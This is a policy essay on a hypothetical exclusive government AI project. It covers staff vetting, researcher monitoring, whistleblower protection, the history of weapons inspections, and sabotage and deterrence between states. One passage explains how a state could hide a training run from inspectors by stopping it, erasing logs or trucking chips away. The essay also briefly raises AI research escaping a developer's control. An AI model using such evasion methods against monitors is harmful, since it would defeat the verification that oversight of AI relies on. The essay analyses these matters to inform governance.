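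The initiative may also have discouraged people from coming. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. That period began before the initiative, so the figure also reflects the general rise in tension.

### The people an AI project would need

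*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are American citizens, so a citizenship rule would not exclude 70% of the staff, but it could still exclude many. In 2024, 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China.

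AI companies have reason to worry about spies. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a listening device in a conference room that executives used. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him. OpenAI found no sign that he had improperly accessed the weights of its models. A rule against hiring foreign citizens would have kept him out, but a check on his foreign contacts might have done so too, while still allowing other Saudis to work there.

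The companies already have some of the security measures of a classified project. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its superintelligence laboratory.

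Khawam and Schnabel would match the checks to the harm each person could do:

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Legal status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking skills | Travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |
| Ability to copy raw weights or switch off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, modelled on a clearance |

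This would confine the most intrusive checks to a few people, and contacts and conduct would usually matter more than nationality. Nationality would still matter because export law often requires a separate licence before a Chinese employee can see controlled technology, and such licences are usually refused under the rules for military technology. Khawam and Schnabel would keep such employees away from certain weapons tests but let them use frontier models.

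A California law lets job applicants request a copy of an outside investigator's report on them, which could reveal what counterintelligence officers know. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This is less fair to applicants, who could lose a job over evidence that neither they nor the employer had seen. Oppenheimer's lawyers similarly had to answer documents they could not read.

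Some politicians think individual checks can't work for Chinese citizens. Eleven senators asked in January 2026 for a ban on Chinese citizens at the national laboratories, arguing that Chinese law obliges them to help China's intelligence services (*US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 financial year. The senators have a point, because someone with a spotless record may still have parents in Shanghai whom officials could threaten. That is a good reason to keep a person away from the weights, but not from every job in the project.

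American policy on foreign staff is inconsistent. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models cut off the company's own foreign employees from those models, as Chow reported. Khawam and Schnabel say that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected. Yet in August the White House promised to attract and retain the best foreign scientists in fields important to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

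Chinese authorities also worry about losing knowledge. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. Such limits can keep a method in the country for a while, but they give talented people a reason not to join.

An American project might want to stop staff who know its secrets from leaving the country. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the State Department had no authority to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations, but in 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. The project could therefore probably restrict the travel of a departing employee who had threatened to reveal secrets. It would have a much weaker case for restricting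 everyone who knew a training method.

### Watching researchers outside the project

An exclusive project would also have to worry about skilled people who never worked for it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on some kinds of research during a general halt. It cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small, so they would have to watch people as well as chips.

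Scher lists 28 measures. The milder ones include interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, and signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way. The more intrusive ones include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, bans on personal phones in the office, sting operations, and lie detectors. Officials would also review some research before publication. He informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, even without perfect detection.

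Screening staff with lie detectors can flag far more innocent people than spies. In 2003 the National Research Council, an American scientific body, considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Scher suggests using even unreliable results to prompt further investigation, but at that rate the project would investigate about 200 innocent researchers for every spy caught.

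He warns that governments could misuse several of his measures for political repression. The danger would be greater under an exclusive project than under a halt, because the people being monitored would include the project's critics and former competitors. This monitoring might be temporary, however, because once AI systems do most AI research, inspectors would gain more from monitoring the systems than from monitoring people, and doing so would raise fewer objections.

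Scher would offer whistleblowers money, protection from retaliation and perhaps asylum for their families. An exclusive project that adopted his plan would pay a rival's staff to reveal secrets while threatening its own staff with prison for doing the same.

### Secrecy and whistleblowing

Each measure that makes leaks less likely also makes it less likely that someone will report abuse. Compartments limit what a spy can learn, but they also keep honest employees from noticing abuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 employees know of a serious abuse and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. If compartments reduce the number who know to 50, the chance falls to 22%. If the project has also selected people so loyal that each has only a 0.05% chance of reporting, it falls to 2.5%.

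The atomic scientists' warnings had little effect. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had refused detailed terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, as the rules required, and Truman never saw it. The Army then classified the petition.

Today, employees of intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress, and agencies are not allowed to revoke their clearances in retaliation. These protections help, but they depend on officials whom the president can remove. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

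A president can also go after the people who help whistleblowers. In March 2025, Trump revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. A federal judge temporarily blocked the decision that December, so courts can sometimes act when a president skips the usual individual review. But Zaid had waited nine months, which is a long time in AI development.

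Closing rival companies would make all of this more serious, because most of the people able to recognise abuse would then work for the project and their careers would depend on its approval.

### Safeguards for staff and critics

Congress could forbid adjudicators from considering a candidate's views on AI risk, on the project's leaders or on whether the project should exist. It could also require the graded checks that Khawam and Schnabel propose. Neither rule would stop an official from disguising a political objection as a worry about character, as Oppenheimer's critics may have done. The project would therefore also need a better appeals process. A panel outside the project could hear each appeal and have the power to restore access. If the evidence had to stay secret, a lawyer with a security clearance could examine it for the candidate, as "special advocates" do in some British cases.

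Several of Scher's measures would work at least as well on the project itself. He points out that federal inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could likewise work inside the project, with access to its training code and the right to interview anyone in private. Hiring some of them from the laboratories the government had closed would preserve part of the independent expertise that Davidson and Hadshar fear losing. Employees could report to these auditors without breaking secrecy law, and a reward for accurate reports would partly make up for the career they might lose.

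People the project rejects and people who leave it would also need a fair offer. The government could pay them while they are barred from similar work, set an end date for the ban, and leave them free to work on other kinds of AI. This would cost little compared with a frontier training run, and fewer of them would have reason to follow Qian.

The auditors would need their own clearances. If the project or the president could revoke those clearances at will, the auditors would be no more independent than the staff, so Congress would have to give the power to revoke them to a body that neither controls.

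## Whether states can be inspected against their will

A government can make laboratories in its own country admit auditors, but it has no such authority over a data centre abroad. If the other state has not agreed to inspection, or agreed only under threat, inspectors still depend on it for visas, roads and safety. States have tried to inspect one another on these terms for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These efforts went furthest in Iraq, where inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of the banned weapons, but the dispute still ended in a war over weapons that no longer existed.

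### Iraq after its defeat

Iraq accepted inspection as a condition of a ceasefire. In April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Security Council passed Resolution 687. According to the United Nations' official chronology, *UNSCOM*, Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear material, and had to accept their destruction unconditionally. The Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to deal with everything except the nuclear programme, which it assigned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

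Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, and an embargo on most of Iraq's trade would last until Iraq complied. Iraq never negotiated these terms, as The Conversation points out in a review of the inspections.

Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September inspectors found many documents about Iraq's attempts to build a nuclear weapon, but officials would not let them take the papers away. The inspectors stayed in the car park for four days, until the Council's president warned that its members might use force. The United Nations records that Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for three weeks in 1992, and that evidence inside suggested someone had removed things in the meantime. In 1997 inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people burning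 documents and tipping the ash into a river.

Some of the best evidence came from outside Iraq. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive biological programme, but denied making weapons. Five weeks later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents hidden on his chicken farm. It now admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon within a year. Inspectors with almost unlimited rights had been in the country for four years without establishing this.

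Even so, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and Iraq's main biological weapons factory. The IAEA removed all the weapon-usable nuclear material it knew of. A UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone.

### When threats stopped working

Threats of force often got inspectors access. After American, British and French air raids in January 1993, Iraq let UNSCOM's aircraft fly into the country again. In February 1998, with American forces gathering nearby, it agreed to let inspectors visit eight "presidential sites" it had put off limits. But that August it suspended cooperation. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff in December, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of bombing. Iraq declared the inspections over, and UNSCOM's inspectors never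 returned.

The threats had lost much of their effect because Iraq no longer expected a reward for giving in. The Arms Control Association's history of the inspections, *Iraq*, points to a 1997 statement by the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, that her government opposed lifting the sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. She implied that they would stay until Saddam fell, although Resolution 687 had promised otherwise. The Security Council was also divided. China, France and Russia had become less willing to support enforcement because they had lost trade with Iraq and the embargo was hurting Iraqi civilians.

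Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argues that inspectors needed troops strong enough to overcome local resistance. Soldiers could have forced open the Ministry of Agriculture, but they would have been less useful for finding out what was in files that had already been removed. An armed force able to go anywhere in a country is also close to an occupation.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work as cover for gathering intelligence, including by listening to the communications of Saddam's security services. UNSCOM had no spy planes or satellites, so it had to rely on governments that did, and some of those governments wanted Saddam gone. Inspectors looking for hidden AI chips would need similar help, and a suspicious state could cite Iraq as a reason to refuse them.

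### Why disarmament did not persuade anyone

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. UNMOVIC's inspectors, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, then made 731 inspections in under four months. They found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles that flew further than the rules allowed, and Iraq began to destroy the missiles. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Council that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later.

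The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to search the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar notice, explains that Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991. Because no inspectors were there to witness it, Iraq could not account for everything it had once owned. Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that he had ordered the weapons destroyed, but his defection made governments more suspicious because it brought to light papers showing how much Iraq had hidden.

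*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice Iraq's leaders faced. The sanctions would stay if they went on denying everything, but revealing more would confirm that they had lied, and the sanctions would probably stay anyway. The leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials, some of whom acted as though they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

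The better inspectors are at finding hidden weapons, the more reassuring it is when they find none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is an even chance that another state has hidden weapons. If inspectors would find such weapons 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 9%. If they would find them only 30% of the time, it lowers the probability only to 41%. After Kamel's defection, governments had good reason to think that inspectors in Iraq missed things, and by 2002 some had other reasons for wanting a war.

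A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI model and later deleted it would have the same difficulty, because nobody can prove that the last copy of a file is gone. Destroyed chips are easier to account for if officials certify the destruction, as Scher and colleagues would require.

### The inspections that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, every member agrees, before it is suspected of anything, that any other member may request a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. It can negotiate the boundaries of the search, but must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The whole process, from notice to entry, can therefore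 take five days.

The Convention also makes an inspection request hard to block. Three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, must vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accusing and accused states cannot vote, and no state has a veto.

Under rules called managed access, the host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, limit which chemicals inspectors test for, and have the inspectors choose rooms at random. But if it does, it must make a reasonable effort to address their suspicions some other way.

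In the Convention's first 28 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about a site, and a search that found nothing would help clear a guilty state. The accused could also retaliate with a request of its own. When Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the Convention's inspectors to identify the poison in England. It did not ask them to search a Russian laboratory, which could have been cleaned in five days.

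Nobody knows how many violations the possibility of a challenge has prevented, so the procedure may be worth more than you would guess from its record. But the United States, at least, has prepared to disobey it. A law Congress passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the Convention doesn't allow. A state with an illegal weapons laboratory could also cite national security to refuse one.

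### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA's version of a challenge is the special inspection, used when a state's declarations and the usual visits do not give the agency enough information. North Korea was the first country to refuse one. In 1992, IAEA tests on samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two buildings nearby that might hold waste from this work, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded to see them.

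North Korea replied that the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The deal put off the special inspection for years and collapsed in 2002, before the inspection had taken place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

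The inspectors were right to be suspicious, but they found the discrepancy using samples that North Korea had let them take, and they could not investigate further without its permission. The United States got an eight-year freeze on plutonium production by offering something in exchange, which was more than the demand for access had achieved.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran has restricted the IAEA's access in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying an agreement that let inspectors visit undeclared sites. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September. On 19 November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. The next day the board demanded a full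 account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again in February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency had since entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station and had received no information about Iran's other declared sites. The position was the same in November, when *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was the only place inspected in the previous quarter and that the bombed sites had been closed to inspectors for almost a year and a half.

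The agency has therefore lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it would normally check every month. With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten bombs. Satellite images have shown vehicles regularly coming and going at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the images cannot show what the vehicles carry. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to see on the day the 2025 attacks began.

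Governments and inspectors both have a reasonable complaint against Iran. Britain, France, Germany and the United States maintain in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that a state cannot suspend its duty to admit inspectors, and that no technical or safety problem now keeps them out. The dispute also began before the bombing, since the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first attack.

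Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador says that blaming Iran for the lost access means "reversing cause and effect". Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but the point does not depend on trusting Iran, because a government that expects more bombing has a reason to conceal where its uranium is, whether or not it wants a weapon.

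In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. It last did so in 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both countries have a veto. Iran's president has said his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

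### Inspecting a data centre abroad

Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among the ways their coalition would look for undeclared chips. An AI inspectorate would face all the difficulties that chemical and nuclear inspectorates face, and it would have less to find.

A thousand H100s fill 125 ordinary servers, which weigh about 16 tonnes in total and would fit in one large lorry. The owner could easily remove them in the five days that the chemical convention allows. Inspectors would then find heavy power cables and cooling equipment connected to nothing. That would be suspicious, but it would not prove what the building had been used for.

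The owner might be able to hide a training run without moving any chips. Specks of uranium can stay on a wall for years, and inspectors can collect them with a cloth, but a training run leaves no such residue. The owner could stop it, erase the logs and start an innocent job on the same chips before the inspectors arrived. To learn what the chips did last month, inspectors would need records that the owner could not alter, made by equipment that was already installed at the time.

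Managed access would also work badly in data centres. The chemical convention lets a host log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still sample the tanks, but in a data centre they need to inspect the computers themselves. One building may hold a bank's records, a military planning system and a suspicious training run. The host would also have to worry about theft, especially by inspectors from the exclusive project's government, since a model with a trillion weights can fit on a pocket-sized storage drive.

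A Security Council resolution authorised the inspections in Iraq, but China, Russia, Britain, France and the United States could each veto any resolution that ordered them to admit inspectors. Without a resolution or China's agreement, an exclusive project's inspectors would have no legal right to enter a Chinese data centre. Countries without a veto might find a protector among those that have one, as Iran has.

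### What can be checked without consent

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, but only with "some participation from monitored countries". The methods they describe vary a good deal in how much they need.

| Check | What the inspected state must allow | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Entry to the building | Keep inspectors out |
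| Location signals from chips | Chips that stay online with their secret keys intact | Disconnect them or fake the signal |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Changes to the wiring and regular visits, but no access to code | Keep the fast connections |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Disclosure of the work, and a data centre both sides trust | Declare nothing |
| Interviews with staff | Private conversations | Coach or threaten the staff |
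| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Punish them or their families |
| Records of chip sales | Nothing, if the chips come from abroad | Smuggle chips or make its own |

If the state refuses outright, only the last two methods can still be used, along with satellite images and ordinary espionage. An enforcer could use them to learn roughly how many foreign chips a country had and where its largest data centres were. They would seldom show what the chips were doing, which the enforcer would need to know to enforce a rule about training.

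Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres. They add that export controls can concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation matters. This would help with a small state that imports every chip, but much less with China.

The inspection methods that best protect a state's secrets also tend to require the most cooperation from that state. A sealed processor on each chip would let a state avoid showing its code to foreigners, but the state would first have to let someone attach it. A government that wants to inspect an unwilling rival must therefore use cruder methods, which the rival has the most reason to resent.

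### What would settle the question

Iraq had lost a war and was under an embargo when it let inspectors in, so its case cannot show whether the same methods would work on a country that was neither defeated nor under embargo. Syria was closer to being such a country. In 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals within a year. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. After the government fell in December 2024, the Convention's inspectors suspected that the country had more than 100 chemical weapons sites, although it had declared only 27. The threat had made Syria give up a large stockpile but not declare everything it had. Syria was also fighting a civil war and depended on Russia, which had helped to arrange the deal,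 so its position was still far from that of a secure great power.

Iran may soon provide better evidence. If it opened its bombed sites to inspectors while the threats continued and got nothing in return, that would suggest that pressure can work on a state that has not surrendered. If it opened them in exchange for sanctions relief or a promise not to attack, the bargain would be the main reason. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could also test its challenge inspection procedure by requesting an inspection over a modest suspicion and accepting one in return.

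Two friendly governments could run a trial of AI inspections at little cost. One would hide a cluster of 1,000 chips somewhere in the country and use it for a forbidden job. The other's inspectors would try to find it and work out what it had been used for, first with five days' notice, then with 12 hours' and then with none. Repeating the exercise would give a detection rate, which would help indicate how much reassurance to take from an inspection that finds nothing. If inspectors usually failed even when the host helped with transport and visas, they would have little chance against a hostile one. The trial still wouldn't show whether a hostile state would let them in, even if they usually succeeded. The United States could test its own willingness to be inspected by inviting Chinese inspectors to a large American data centre on 12 hours' notice.

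## Whether sabotage, strikes or war could stop a rival state

If a state refuses inspectors and endures sanctions, an exclusive project must either tolerate a rival or use force. Advocates of force expect it to stop the rival, or at least delay it, while sceptics expect the attacked state to try harder and hide its work better. Nearly all the evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons, starting with the four years when only the United States had them.

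### Preventive war, 1945 to 1950

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its enemy to be more dangerous later. Soon after the Second World War, General Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country it didn't trust to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread after the war, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never attacking first.

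They also had practical reasons to hesitate. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, with few aircraft able to carry them. A May 1949 military study estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of the country's industry without forcing it to surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, because analysts had not finished studying the fallout that an American aircraft had collected. A president who relied on that estimate to attack at the last safe moment would have waited too long.

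Some Americans then argued for war more openly. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out their case that the American advantage would only shrink, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy American industry however many bombs the United States had. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel peace. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered. Truman rejected preventive war on the radio, calling it a weapon of dictators. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) recounts that in January he had already responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb and a review of American policy. The review also rejected preventive war, partly on the grounds that an atomic attack would probably leave the Soviet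 Union able to dominate most of Europe and Asia.

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964. A State Department study concluded that bombing would probably do serious political harm and only delay the programme. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

Nobody knows whether either attack would have worked, but the United States decided against both when neither target could reply with nuclear weapons. China and Russia now can, so attacking either to protect an AI monopoly would be much more dangerous.

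### Osirak and Stuxnet

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel was convinced that Iraq meant to use it for a secret weapons programme. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by Israel's own justification, since it destroyed the reactor. The blog Duck of Minerva quotes the stronger claim that the raid ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good.

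Iraqi sources that became available later suggest otherwise. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but ten years later the country was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* adds that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, so destroying it may have gained Israel little time.

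Saddam never got a bomb, but this is weak evidence that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor worked. He invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, and inspectors then dismantled his nuclear programme. If he had not invaded, Israel might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1990s. Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor in Syria is a better example of success, since Syria never rebuilt it. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and had little capacity to build another reactor alone.

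Sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but it may also do less damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and reportedly made by the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

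### The strikes on Iran

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed the country for 12 days, and the United States joined on the tenth. They destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years.

The known plants have stayed out of operation for longer than the lowest estimates implied. PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that he saw no evidence of repairs at the sites damaged in 2025 and 2026. Few countries could have rebuilt such plants while expecting more bombs, so the lack of repairs is evidence that force can delay a programme.

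But the attackers now know much less about what remains, because Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. Diplomats believe that the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen, is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. The IAEA admits in a confidential report that it doesn't know whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

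Iran's leaders may also want a bomb more than they did before. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building one. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, the usual level for weapons. This could be a bargaining threat.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes can halt a programme for a time, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Braut-Hegghammer points out that the attacker must then choose between striking again, containing the country and overthrowing its government. The United States and Israel struck again after eight months.

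### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A threat might achieve more than an attack if it persuaded a rival never to start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and in the end might attack targets unrelated to AI. Each state would know this in advance, so none would make the attempt.

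Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that the name imitates, relies on retaliation instead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why retaliation would not restrain an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth about 12 when *π* is 90%, but 910 when *π* is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking pointless. The model assumes that a state which builds AGI and keeps control of it dominates every rival completely, so nobody can retaliate afterwards. Rivals who want to stop it have to act beforehand.

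An exclusive project would face this threat as much as any other. Hendrycks and colleagues count this in favour of their system, because they think a project aimed at monopoly would be easy to see and would provoke attack. Merging several laboratories could make sabotage easier by leaving a rival fewer targets, although a government project would probably be better defended. Supporters of a monopoly who claim a right to sabotage others should expect others to claim the same right against them.

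The project could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses mechanisms that would lock or degrade important American assets, such as AI systems or weapons, if credible evidence showed that the United States had struck first. But the government might train new systems without the lock. A related idea is to use defences that block only a first strike, but each side would have an incentive to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to evade.

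### Whether the threat would be believed

MAIM requires states to be able to tell when a rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. Hendrycks suggests drawing that line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors. MIRI's essay objects that laboratories automate research gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand them by threatening sabotage. The essay calls this circular, because the threat is only credible if a state can already see what its rival is doing.

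AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state might wrongly treat chips bought for ordinary cloud computing as a bid for superintelligence, or overlook a better training method that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, much as the Soviet atomic bomb had surprised their predecessors. If each side fears an attack and cannot tell how far ahead the other is, both have a reason to attack first.

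Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested exactly where the line is. They also think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But vagueness is riskier here than in the cyberattack example, because a rival's research can speed up without anyone outside noticing, while a national blackout is obvious when it happens.

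They also argue that sabotage can be worthwhile without stopping a rival, because it could slow the rival down, force it to spend money on defences and push it towards safer methods. In its essay, MIRI accepts that sabotage could cause delay but doubts that it would deter a state that expects either to dominate the world or to lose everything. In two tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going. MIRI recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the making of chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would require many of the same hardware controls as an exclusive project.

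The most basic disagreement is about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable, and would put data centres far from cities so that strikes would kill fewer people. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND research organisation, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that a first strike would fail. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one side wins. Frelinger and Mueller also prefer resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

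If progress is that gradual, resilience is clearly the better policy, because neither side has a reason to risk war. If AI research could suddenly escape one developer's control, well-protected data centres would make that research harder to stop. Partial protection might be the worst arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten each other only with missiles.

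### What bombing data centres could achieve

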